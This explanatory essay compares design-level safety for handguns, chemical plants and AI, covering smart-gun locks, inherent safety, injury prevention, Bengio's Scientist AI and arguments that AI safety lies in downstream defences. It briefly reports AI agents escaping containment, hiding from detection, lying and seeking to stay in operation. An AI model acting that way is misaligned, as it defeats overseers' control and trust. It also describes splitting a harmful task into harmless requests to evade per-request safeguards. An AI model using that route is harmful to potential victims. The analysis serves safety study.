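# Can a Dangerous Technology Be Made Safe by Design? Weapons, Tools and AI

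## What it means to build safety into a dangerous thing

Safety by design is the attempt to limit the harm a technology can do by building in protective features, such as a car's crumple zone. These features, called design-level safeguards, differ from rules about who may own a technology or how they may use it, such as seat-belt laws. Engineers have designed machinery and chemical plants this way for generations, mostly to prevent accidents. This is harder with technologies that people also use to hurt each other on purpose, such as guns, explosives and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Some people think good design can make even these safe, or at least much safer. Others think it cannot, because the harm comes from what people choose to do.

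### Handguns and three kinds of harm

Designers have built or at least proposed a safeguard for each of the main ways a handgun comes to hurt someone.

The oldest safety device on a gun is the safety catch, a lever or button that blocks the trigger or firing mechanism until the shooter moves it. Many pistols also have an internal block that holds the firing pin back unless someone pulls the trigger, so that a dropped gun does not go off. Both devices prevent accidents, but they don't stop a person who wants to fire, because that person can move the catch and pull the trigger.

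A more ambitious design is the gun that recognises its owner. Greene's *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (2013), a survey for the US Justice Department, describes the usual arrangement. One component checks who is holding the gun, for instance by reading a fingerprint or a radio tag in a ring, and then releases another component that otherwise blocks firing. By 2013, at least three such guns were ready or nearly ready for production. The design prevents unauthorised use, which is use by someone who should not have the gun, such as a child who finds it in a drawer, a burglar, or a suspect who wrenches it from a police officer. Some of these cases are rare. The National Academy of Engineering's *Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns* (2005) reports that 50 of the 616 American officers killed on duty between 1994 and 2003 died by their own weapon, and that firearm accidents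 killed 72 American children aged 14 or under in 2001. Unauthorised use overlaps a little with accidents, because a child who accidentally fires a gun is also an unauthorised user.

Who counts as authorised can also change. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Owner-Authorized Handguns*, Philip Cook, a professor of public policy at Duke University, listed four ways guns pass from lawful owners to people not allowed to have them: transfer within a household, seizure by an assailant, theft, and sale or gift in the second-hand market. He estimated that 500,000 or more guns a year are stolen from American homes alone. A gun that works only with a ring is of little use to a thief who lacks the ring, but a willing seller can hand over the ring with the gun. A fingerprint lock would be a greater obstacle to such a sale, because somebody would have to reprogram it.

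The National Academy of Engineering's standard for any handgun is that it must fire when the owner wants it to and must not fire otherwise. A gun that met this standard perfectly would fire for an owner intent on murder or suicide, which was the main complaint of a 1998 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *‘Smart’ Guns Are a Dumb Idea*. Harmful use by someone who rightfully has the thing is misuse, and it seems to be a large part of the problem. In *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.*, Gramlich (2026) counted 44,447 American gun deaths in 2024, including 27,593 suicides and 15,364 homicides. Only 450, about one per cent, were accidents, though there would presumably be more without safety catches. These figures do not show who owned the guns. Many people who kill themselves use a relative's or friend's gun, so a gun that recognised its owner might prevent some suicides, but not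 those of people who use their own guns.

To prevent misuse, a gun would need a way to distinguish justified shots from unjustified ones. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes a weapon that locks itself when its software classifies firing as unethical, but reports trying the idea only in simple computer simulations.

A designer could go further and make a gun that cannot hurt anybody. This would rule out accidents, unauthorised use and misuse, but no police officer would carry the gun, because its purpose is to be able to wound. Most of the technologies in dispute differ from guns in having a useful function distinct from the harmful one. Whether a designer can remove the harmful function and keep the useful one is an open question that has to be settled case by case.

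### Inherent safety

Chemical engineers have the most developed theory of how to remove a hazard, which began with the explosion of a vapour cloud at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, in June 1974. According to Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the principal cause was a badly engineered bypass. The explosion was so large because the plant, which was oxidising cyclohexane, held a great deal of this flammable liquid and kept it hot and under pressure, above its normal boiling point, so that anything that escaped turned at once into vapour and spray. In a later review of the field, the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz explained that the plant needed so much because little of the raw material reacted on each pass and most of it had to be recirculated many times. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he regarded such processes as inefficient as well as hazardous. With a smaller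 stock, a cooler process or a more distant control room, the same failure would have done far less damage.

Kletz, then at the chemical company ICI, drew the general lesson in a 1977 lecture and a 1978 paper, both titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Engineers normally found the hazards in a plant and then added protective equipment to control them. Kletz asked whether the hazards had to be there at all. Inherent safety means removing or shrinking a hazard instead of adding devices to control it.

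Engineers now group the ways of building safety into a dangerous process under four headings: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. (Kletz's original proposal covered only quantities, materials and operating conditions, as the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010) recounts; simplifying got its own heading later.) Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, gives examples. A European company that used phosgene, a very toxic gas, had to store many tons of it. It minimised the hazard by developing a process that made phosgene on demand and fed it straight to the next stage without storing it. Manufacturers of acrylate esters used to make them from acetylene and carbon monoxide, using a toxic nickel compound. Most now substitute a process that starts from propylene, which is still flammable,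 but avoids most of the toxic materials. Another plant moderated its hazard by switching from pure ammonia to a 28 per cent solution in water, which cut the distance a dangerous cloud could drift after a leak by a factor of up to ten. Kletz described a plant that needed simplifying because two valves that had to work together were on different floors, with a man at each. Someone moved one valve next to the other, which removed the risk of a misunderstanding.

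Hendershot uses a lawn mower to show how inherent safety differs from added protection. The hazard is a fast, sharp blade. A string trimmer has no blade, so it is inherently safer. The metal deck over the mower's blade is a passive protection because it works just by being there. The switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle is active, because a mechanism has to respond. Teaching the operator to wear steel-toed shoes is procedural. Reliability usually falls in that order, from inherent to procedural, although real systems need most of these. Kletz insisted that even passive protection is not inherent safety. Fire insulation can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back, whereas a material that cannot burn does not need it. In CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Hendershot similarly described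 an inherent safeguard as one so basic to the design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process itself.

Inherent safety would be very welcome in a gun or an AI model, but its own advocates admit that it has limits. It is always relative to a particular hazard. Refrigerators once ran on ammonia and sulphur dioxide. The chlorofluorocarbons that replaced them in the 1930s did not have the same toxicity or flammability, but they turned out to harm the environment. It is also not always possible to remove a hazard. The CEP article gives petrol as an example. As with a gun, what makes petrol dangerous also makes it useful, in this case its flammability, so an engineer can only keep less of it around and handle it well.

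A further limit matters more for weapons and AI. Kletz was thinking about accidents caused by leaks, corroded equipment and honest mistakes. The plant's operator is on his side, because a company that has got rid of a tank of phosgene doesn't want it back. Somebody who plans to do harm, by contrast, wants the hazard. Hendershot lists dynamite as a case of moderation, because Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to handle by soaking it into an inert carrier. This made it safer for quarrymen, but it also made it much more convenient for bombers and did nothing to protect their targets.

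Engineers later tried to extend the idea to cover attackers. The Center for Chemical Process Safety wrote its 2010 definition for the US Department of Homeland Security, which feared that terrorists would release toxic chemicals. The definition lists "intentional harm" alongside human error and equipment failure, and Kletz endorsed it. The Center found no agreement on how much security the approach would provide. Some benefit seems clear, since an attacker who blows up an empty tank releases nothing. But this assumes that the attacker is an outsider and that the plant's owner has agreed to store less of the chemical, whereas an owner who intends harm can refill the tank.

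### Dual use and general-purpose technology

Phosgene is an ingredient for the chemical industry, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Things or knowledge that serve both beneficial and harmful ends are called dual-use. The label is not very informative by itself, since it also fits kitchen knives. How closely the two uses are entangled matters more. In computer security they are very hard to separate, because a tool that finds weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, treats this as a current problem for AI. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, restricting harmful uses can slow the development of defensive ones, such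 as AI agents that find weaknesses before attackers do.

AI is also a general-purpose technology, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term "general-purpose AI" to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A lawn mower has one job, so its designer can fit a guard closely around it. The maker of a general-purpose AI system does not know what customers will ask for, and the same question about a poison might come from a nurse or a poisoner. Safeguards therefore have to handle both good and harmful uses that their designers never thought of.

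### Where safety can sit in an AI system

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. A computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until they predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, and they reward it for refusing harmful requests. The model's tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same numbers as its knowledge, and learning to refuse does not usually erase that knowledge.

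Before training a model, developers can filter hazardous material out of the data so that the model does not learn it. This data filtering is the closest thing AI has to Kletz's empty tank. Developers can also build safety into the trained model, for example by teaching it to refuse some requests. The model then has to tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, like the gun that judges the shot. Finally, developers can surround the model with separate programs that screen requests and answers, and with monitoring that lets a company notice a suspicious customer. Chemical engineers would call this added protective equipment.

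The remaining safeguards lie outside the technology itself. Access control means deciding who may have or use it, by licence, verification or custody. A company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse a customer. It loses that control if it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters, alter them and run the model without the screening software. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the 2026 assessment found misuse of such models harder to prevent and trace. Downstream defences protect the people and systems that could be harmed. An email filter works the same whether a person or a model wrote a fraudulent message, and whether or not the model's maker took any care. Stronger protection for critical infrastructure, which IISD says the assessment also calls for, is another downstream defence.

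### Four views and five questions

There are four competing views on how much design can do to make a dangerous thing safe. The first is that designers can build safety into the thing itself. The second is that safety depends on how the thing is used, and so on people and laws. The third relies on several layers of protection because any single layer will fail. The fourth, and most restrictive, is that some things are safe only when kept out of reach. Five questions underlie the disagreement. Can a designer remove the harmful function and keep the useful one? Can the thing distinguish a good use from a bad one? Will the safeguard still work if an owner tries to remove it? Will the people it blocks find another way? Will anyone make, buy and keep the safer version?

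## The case that safety can be designed in

### Changing the product instead of the person

The best evidence that design can make people safer comes from the roads. Safety campaigners had traditionally tried to make drivers behave better, usually without much success. William Haddon, an American physician who led the federal road-safety agency and later an insurers' research institute, thought they should change the cars and the roads instead. He reasoned that an injury needs energy, such as the motion of a car or the heat of a stove, to reach the body faster or in greater amounts than it can bear, just as an infection needs a germ. Blocking or reducing that energy can prevent the injury, no matter whose fault it would have been.

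In 1973, Haddon set out ten strategies for reducing the harm that hazards cause. The most basic is not to create the hazard, which Kletz proposed for chemical plants four years later. Runyan and Baker, in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, suggest that applying this strategy might mean not manufacturing certain types of handgun. Most of Haddon's other strategies change the surroundings so that the hazard does less damage, and they require little or no action from the person at risk.

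*Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) argues that safety measures work better when nobody has to remember to do anything. Purifying a city's water is better than telling everyone to boil it. Baker and Haddon preferred airbags to seat belts for the same reason, since an airbag inflates without any action by the driver. A professionally made series of television messages had failed to increase belt use. A buzzer and warning light had no substantial effect either, because most people found ways around them. Even in cars that would not start unless the people in front handled their belts first, only about half of the drivers wore belts, compared with a quarter in other cars.

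In 1985, *Prevention of Injury*, a chapter of the US National Academies' report *Injury in America*, ranked automatic protection as generally the most effective approach, followed by legal requirements and then persuasion. A fundamental reason is that the people at greatest risk tend to be the hardest to influence. Teenagers and drunk drivers were less likely than others to wear seat belts even where the law required it, and drivers who had lost their licences were more likely than licensed drivers to be in fatal crashes. The same ranking applies to poisons in the home. A manufacturer can put less than a toxic dose in each container, which protects a child even if the parents leave it open. A childproof cap is less effective because it works only while it is on, and telling parents to lock the cabinet is the least effective.

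These findings support a general argument for design. A manufacturer can put a safeguard in every unit, so that it covers every user, including those who would ignore a warning or break a law. If the safeguard works automatically, nobody has to stay alert. It also acts before the harm. A court can only punish a killer afterwards, which is no help to the victim and may not deter someone who expects to die too. And a safeguard can be worth having without being perfect. Baker and Haddon judged safety measures by how much they reduced total losses. (They rejected the saying that a measure is worth it if it saves just one life, because the same money might save several lives elsewhere.)

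They also distinguished the main cause of an injury from the best way to prevent it. Studies at the time found that at least half of the drivers who died in crashes they had apparently caused had been drinking. Stopping people from drinking may still not be the best remedy, because a guardrail or an airbag can save a life whether the driver was drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, or had a burst tyre. By the same reasoning, someone could accept that the shooter is the main cause of a shooting and still think that changing guns would save more lives than trying to change people.

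### How far to design out the user

In nanotechnology and synthetic biology, this approach is known as safe-by-design. Some people use the term to mean assessing risks while a product is still in development, and others use it to mean absolute safety. The ethicists van de Poel and Robaey (2017), in *Safe-by-Design*, use it to mean building in measures that reduce risk, and consider absolute safety impossible. One of their examples is the kill switch, a genetic mechanism that makes a modified cell stop functioning. About one cell in a million escapes safeguards of this kind. A millilitre of dense bacterial culture can hold a billion cells, so about a thousand would survive. Some biologists call such mechanisms inherent safety, which is misleading because the switch controls the hazard without removing it.

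Much of what goes wrong with a technology depends on how people use it, so designers have a reason to give users as little choice as possible. They can make an electric saw that is safe even when someone uses it for the wrong job, or a product that works in only one way. Van de Poel and Robaey think this is often a mistake. Users are often among the first to notice a hazard that the designers missed, and they can improvise a response only if the design leaves them room. They also think it is undemocratic for designers alone to decide how everyone else may use a technology. They would rather have designers and users share responsibility, and one of their conditions for transferring responsibility to a new owner is that the owner can understand and change the technology.

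Dual-use technologies are a partial exception. When the same technique can produce a helpful organism or a deadly one, van de Poel and Robaey accept that it may be wise to deny users some choices, although they doubt that design could ever rule out harmful uses completely. This exception matters a great deal for guns and AI, because an owner who can modify either one to repair an unexpected fault can probably also modify it to remove a safeguard.

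### Guns that lock themselves

Bringsjord and colleagues want to take away the choice to murder someone with a gun. They imagine a different version of the 2019 shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. Software monitors the gunman's rifle on his way to the shop and holds a list of where and for what purposes the rifle may fire. The software alerts the police, then rules out self-defence in the car park and locks the rifle. If the man then attacks people with a knife, the officers' guns still work, although similar software controls them.

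For this to work, the software would have to establish what a person intends and whether the intended act is permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues write both in a formal logic, with symbols for what people know, believe, want, intend and ought to do, so that a program called ShadowProver can derive a verdict as a mathematical proof. Their basic rule is that killing innocent people is wrong because it cuts them off from all their future goals. The exceptions come from the doctrine of double effect, a traditional ethical principle for acts that have both good and bad results. In their version, such an act is permissible only if it meets all of these conditions:

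- The act is not forbidden in itself.
- The good results outweigh the bad ones by some margin.
- The person intends the good results and none of the bad ones.
- The bad results are not the means of achieving the good ones.
- The person would rather not have had to act at all.

In the first simulation, a gunman is about to shoot an innocent person. ShadowProver proves that the shot is forbidden and cannot prove that double effect excuses it, so the gun locks. The proof takes less than a second on a laptop. In the second simulation, a shot would kill the gunman and save four police officers. ShadowProver takes three seconds to prove that the gun must not lock. (This presumably means treating the gunman's death as a side effect of stopping him, a move that philosophers have long disputed.)

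The simulations show that a computer can apply a precise moral rule to a given set of facts in a few seconds. This is some progress, since a rule has to be written down precisely before anyone can build it into a gun. Three seconds is a long wait for an officer under fire, but the researchers had not tried to speed the program up. The simulations cannot show whether a gun could obtain the facts. The researchers supplied each person's intentions as premises, whereas a real system would have to infer them from sensors, in a crowd, within moments. The Next Web's *Researchers propose ‘ethically correct AI’ for smart guns* (2021), a sympathetic report, concedes that it takes a leap of faith to believe software could tell a home invasion from domestic violence.

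Bringsjord and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that criminals will get guns from makers who leave the software out. Their reply is that the software could also run on sensors across a city and stop attackers on their way. That might work, but it would mean watching everybody, and it gives up on making the gun itself safe. Their proposed answer to the second objection, that hackers will remove the software, is to build the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter, though they admit that this needs a longer discussion.

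Zaid Al-Ali makes a less ambitious proposal in *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (2026), an essay on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. His "limited-target firearm" would block the trigger when it recognised certain kinds of target that are blatantly illegal to shoot at, such as a child, without working out anyone's intentions. Some military and precision rifles already have sights that identify and track a target to help the user hit it, and Al-Ali would use the same technology to prevent shots. He wants governments to encourage research first, for instance through public funding, and to consider requiring the feature in all new civilian and military guns only if it proves effective and reliable.

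Some object that this would interfere with human agency. Al-Ali replies that the law already accepts such interference. Many countries require new cars to have automatic emergency braking, which brakes when sensors detect a likely collision and the driver has not reacted. Regulators also require oxygen cylinders to have fittings that don't match any other gas supply, so that a health worker cannot give carbon dioxide to a patient who needs oxygen. Others object that attackers would switch to different targets or methods. Al-Ali thinks the policy could still reduce total harm, just as steering-wheel locks are useful even though a determined thief can tow the car. He also expects the software to make mistakes, but notes that people are coming to accept self-driving cars, which make mistakes too, because they may do less harm than human drivers.

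### From accidents to misuse

Most of these precedents concern accidents, which makes them weaker evidence about misuse. Emergency braking does what the driver would have done with quicker reactions, so few drivers have much reason to disable it, but a gunman has a strong reason to disable a lock. Al-Ali opens with a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, which the attacker had apparently planned, but his most persuasive example is a soldier who panics and fires at a shadow that is really a child. If the rifle locks, the soldier is very unlikely to draw a pistol and shoot the child on purpose. This is a good reason to try the device on army rifles, but someone planning to kill schoolchildren would look for a gun without it.

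The gas fitting is a closer precedent, because regulators intend it to prevent deliberate misconnection as well as mistakes. Giving a patient the wrong gas is never right, so the fitting can block that connection every time, whatever the motive. By contrast, a murder and a lawful act of self-defence may involve the same gun, the same movement and similar-looking people. The fitting also blocks only one of the ways a nurse could deliberately kill a patient.

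Injury research has some better precedents for misuse, because they involve people who intend harm. Baker and Haddon counted suicidal drivers among the people an airbag could save. *Prevention of Injury* cites evidence that making popular methods of suicide less available can greatly reduce the suicide rate, and recommends trials of changes such as putting fewer antidepressant pills in each bottle. However, people who want to kill themselves may give up more readily than people who want to kill others.

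The point about high-risk groups applies well to people who plan violence, who are presumably even harder to influence than teenage drivers. A protection that does not rely on their obedience would be very valuable. But the argument also assumes that nobody will try to defeat the safeguard, which is a poor assumption here. An airbag works as long as the driver leaves it alone. Yet most drivers found ways around the seat-belt buzzer, even though it was there for their own benefit, and a murderer would have a much stronger motive.

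Al-Ali is right that a safeguard need only reduce total harm, but several partial failures can make that reduction small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the guns used in homicides have a lock, the lock recognises 80 per cent of the shots it should stop, a quarter of the people it stops disable it, and half of the rest kill their victim in some other way. The lock then prevents 15 per cent of gun homicides (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5), minus any deaths it causes by blocking legitimate self-defence. That is about 2,300 of the 15,364 American gun homicides in 2024, which would be a very good result for any policy. If only one gun in twenty had the lock, the number would be about 230. The lower figure might be realistic for a long time, because old guns would remain in use. Baker and Haddon similarly warned that airbags would take many years to reach most cars even if every new car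 had them.

### An AI without goals of its own

AI developers rely on much the same argument when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Every copy of the model has the training, and it doesn't depend on users behaving well. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has a more ambitious plan. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop AI that is safe by design. The main hazard he wants to remove is that an AI system might pursue goals nobody gave it.

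In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped containment and tried to avoid detection, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced such behaviour to how developers train models. Models learn to imitate the writing of people who had goals, and a model that developers have rewarded for finishing tasks and pleasing people goes on behaving as if it were seeking those rewards. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps towards almost any goal, so a capable system may take them without being asked. If training causes the problem, different training might prevent it, and Bengio thinks it can when combined with effective governance.

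*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, called Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Before training, software sorts the data to separate facts from claims. If a web page describes a drug as harmless, for example, the data records that the page's author made this claim on a certain date. The predictor has to judge from all the evidence whether the drug really is harmless. This is meant to let the predictor learn from human writing without adopting the writers' opinions or aims.

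Training then brings the predictor's answers closer to those of Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical method for updating beliefs on evidence. The probability it assigns to a statement in a given context should approximate the one that follows from some initial assumptions and a fixed set of observations. Nothing that happens after the predictor answers affects its training, a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. This method is meant to avoid the flattery that a chatbot may learn when developers reward it for pleasing people.

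Separate code decides what to do with the predictions. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of certain harms, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is above a set threshold, the code withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues support the design with a mathematical proof. To get past the harm check, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few of the possible predictors would do so and that nothing in the training directly rewards it, so the chance of producing one is small. The proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the sorting software must achieve but do not yet provide a complete algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has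 no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case and not an absolute guarantee. Gun designers have to trade usefulness against safety, but the paper makes the attractive claim that the predictor involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes it useful also makes deception unlikely.

Governments have found the idea persuasive. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars. In LawZero's (2026) announcement, the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described the aim as "inherently safe" AI. In Kletz's sense, that fairly describes the predictor, because an AI system with no goals of its own would have none to restrain. The harm check, however, is added protection.

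But the design is inherently safe only against hidden goals, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse of an honest predictor. An honest forecast of whether a plan will succeed could be as useful to a criminal as to the police. When LawZero launched, Verdict reported that its mission included reducing deliberate misuse. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio has since acknowledged that even a safe method could be misused and so also needs strong governance.

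The predictor might still help against misuse indirectly. LawZero wants to use it first to monitor other AI systems and block actions that are too likely to cause harm, which could include those requested by a malicious user. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Whoever runs the other system would have to install the monitor and leave it on, which a company might well do but a criminal with an open-weight model would not.

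## The case that safety lies in the use, not the thing

Many people think a technology's safety depends on how people use it and how well others can protect themselves. They reason that a gun in a drawer hurts nobody, and neither does a language model on a disk, so designers are working on the wrong problem. The best-known version of this view is the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people".

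### Neutral tools and low bridges

In *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg treats the slogan as an example of what most people believe about technology, that things are neutral and what matters is who uses them and why. America's National Rifle Association uses the slogan to oppose gun control, but it doesn't support that conclusion very well. If everything depends on the person holding the gun, it matters a great deal who gets one, which is an argument for licences and background checks.

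Philosophers rarely defend neutrality explicitly. Heyndels names one clear exception, Joseph Pitt, who used the slogan in the title of a 2014 article. Pitt thinks of a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument from two premises: a thing contains values, in any interesting sense, only if people can identify them by examining it, and people can't do so. The plans of a road bridge give heights and depths, and Pitt asks where the values are among these numbers. He also asks whose values a university football stadium would contain, since the university's president may see it as a symbol of prestige and a player may see it as a step towards a professional career.

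Pitt chose a bridge because of a famous example in Winner (1980), *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which describes about 200 low overpasses on Long Island, New York. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too little for a twelve-foot bus. According to Winner, the master builder Robert Moses wanted to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, off his parkways and away from Jones Beach. Historians have disputed this story, but Winner's argument does not depend on anyone intending harm. The mechanical tomato harvester, for example, reduced Californian growers' costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody seems to have planned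 this; it resulted from the machine's size and price, whatever the intentions of the farmers who bought it.

Kroes and van de Poel offer a more precise test in *Can technology embody values?* (2014). A thing embodies a value if its designers built it to promote that value and the design actually helps to do so. A sea dike embodies safety because its function of keeping out floods is hardly distinguishable from safety. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. Miller adds that embodied values are not always obvious. Many people never notice that the bars dividing a city bench into seats also stop homeless people from sleeping on it.

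These replies are convincing, especially against the slogan, because manufacturers design most guns to be able to wound. But they don't show that a designer can prevent misuse. A bread knife has a harmless purpose but can still injure people, because the edge that slices bread also cuts skin. Even if Pitt is right that a gun is only metal, a lock on it might still save lives. The debate about values therefore has little bearing on misuse, which depends much more on whether the good and bad uses need the same features.

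### An email with nothing wrong in it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case about AI without assuming that technology is neutral. They published their essay *AI safety is not a model property* in March 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, the use of scam emails to trick people into opening malicious links or attachments. In their own small tests, language models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person.

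It might seem obvious that a model should refuse to write them. But the text of a phishing email can be perfectly ordinary. It might remind an employee of an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, and the scammer has no reason to show that page to the model. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would be absurd. The general argument runs roughly as follows:

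1. Whether an output does harm often depends on the context in which somebody uses it.
2. A person who intends harm can hide that context from the model.
3. A safeguard inside the model can respond only to what the model receives.
4. The safeguard must therefore allow both the good and the bad uses of such an output, or block both.
5. Blocking both usually costs too much.
6. The main defences against misuse must therefore be outside the model.

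The scammer has not broken any rule, because the model is supposed to write emails. This differs from the more familiar problem of people tricking models into breaking their rules, which Narayanan and Kapoor think developers could potentially fix. They find the scammer problem elsewhere too. A model cannot tell whether an essay question is somebody's homework. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context afterwards. In research they cite, true but misleading posts on social media did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy.

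In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model could judge intentions better if it had extensive access to a user's personal information. But this would violate the security principle of giving each system no more access than it needs, and it would create a new store of private data that thieves could steal. Bringsjord and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with guns, since their software could judge a gunman's intentions only by watching him. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that an attacker can divide a job into harmless steps, such as collecting public profiles and drafting a message. No single request reveals the plan, because only the attacker's own program connects the steps.

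They allow some exceptions. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is objectionable whatever anyone does with it, and they think it important to train models to refuse to produce it. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They originally listed sexual images of adults who had not consented as an exception too, but now treat these as an example of the rule because a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether someone has consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, because much less would be lost than by blocking all emails.

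This correction shows how much the argument depends on the fifth premise. A model that cannot tell good requests from bad ones can still refuse a whole category, and sometimes it should. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the requests in a category are harmful, that refusing a harmful one prevents an amount of harm *H*, and that refusing a legitimate one loses a benefit *B*. Refusing them all is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If one email request in a thousand came from a scammer (an invented figure), stopping that request would have to do more than 999 times as much good as answering a legitimate one. That is very unlikely, partly because the scammer can write the email himself. Refusing every request could easily be worthwhile in a category that is much more dangerous and has fewer legitimate uses.

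### Marginal risk and downstream defence

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing means already allow. To estimate it, an analyst asks what an attacker could do with older models, a search engine or no computer at all, and how many of the resulting attacks existing defences would stop. A model can be very good at a harmful task and still add little risk if attackers can already do the task without it, as the scammer can, or if defenders can already block it.

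Narayanan and Kapoor helped develop a framework of this kind for open-weight models. In early 2024, an analysis using the framework found that the marginal risk of such models was low for automatically finding software flaws but substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. The first finding may no longer hold, because by 2026, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into software that people had believed secure. The choice of baseline also matters, because if analysts compare each model only with the one before it, each increase in risk can look small while the total becomes large.

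To counter phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor would improve the defences that already protect people from human scammers, such as email filters, lists of malicious websites, browser protections and staff training. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the points at which somebody has to buy materials. They would also have companies look for misuse after the event, which they consider much easier than building good judgement into a model. An investigator can study hundreds of requests from one account and may have an actual attack as evidence of intent, whereas the model has to judge each request as it arrives. The fear of losing an account or going to prison may also deter some people. However, only a company that runs the model itself can look for misuse in this way, and in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had little reliable evidence of how well it worked.

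They would keep testing models for dangerous abilities, but the purpose would be to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. They see no point in testing whether a model can be misused, because any model can be. They think outsiders should lead this work, since a developer that found an ability it could not remove would have to admit that it was releasing a model useful to attackers.

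Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that downstream defence shifts the burden from the company that makes the model to everybody else. For instance, any video might now be fake, so everyone has to learn new ways of deciding what to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden, but that the law cannot make them.

### Why nobody can build a harmless computer

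Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The writer Cory Doctorow had already used the example of the wheel to explain why such a computer is impossible. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk to a hackers' conference, he said that bank robbers escape in vehicles with wheels, but no legislature would try to stop them by changing the wheel, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. A legislature could reasonably ban hands-free phones from cars, however, because a car still works without one.

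A general-purpose computer carries out a small set of simple instructions, and every program is an arrangement of those instructions. Harmful programs use the same ones as spreadsheets and games, so there is nothing to remove that only harmful programs need. Doctorow thinks politicians often treat a program as a feature that the manufacturer can simply leave out, like a car's phone, when computers are more like the car's wheels. In a later talk, *Dead canary in the coalmine*, he called the computer's generality "an iron law of nature".

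A manufacturer can, however, add software that watches what the computer is doing and stops certain programs. Doctorow describes the result as a fully functional computer with spyware on it. One of his examples is Sony, which shipped six million music CDs with software that hid itself from the computer's owner and blocked attempts to read the sound files. Earlier copy protection had annoyed paying customers without stopping pirates, because one expert could defeat it and share the result with everyone else. Doctorow expected other industries to demand similar controls as computers spread into cars, radios and 3D printers. He admitted that some programs would frighten even him. Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning* quotes him accepting a duty to reduce the harm done by general-purpose computers, but without spyware.

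Only part of this argument carries over to AI. A manufacturer cannot make a computer that runs every AI model except the dangerous ones, for the reason Doctorow gives. But a model is not general in the same strict sense, because its abilities depend on its training, and developers do not have to train it on everything. Data filtering might produce a model that writes excellent emails but contains little information about poisons, which would be like selling a car without a phone. Training a model to refuse is more like Doctorow's locked computer, because the ability remains.

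### Pens, browsers and power

Doctorow also worried about who would control the locks. Winner had raised a similar concern that if power stations widely used plutonium as fuel, governments might resort to wiretaps and covert surveillance, even of ordinary citizens, to prevent theft. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard most fears what a few companies might do with the power that AI safety rules would give them.

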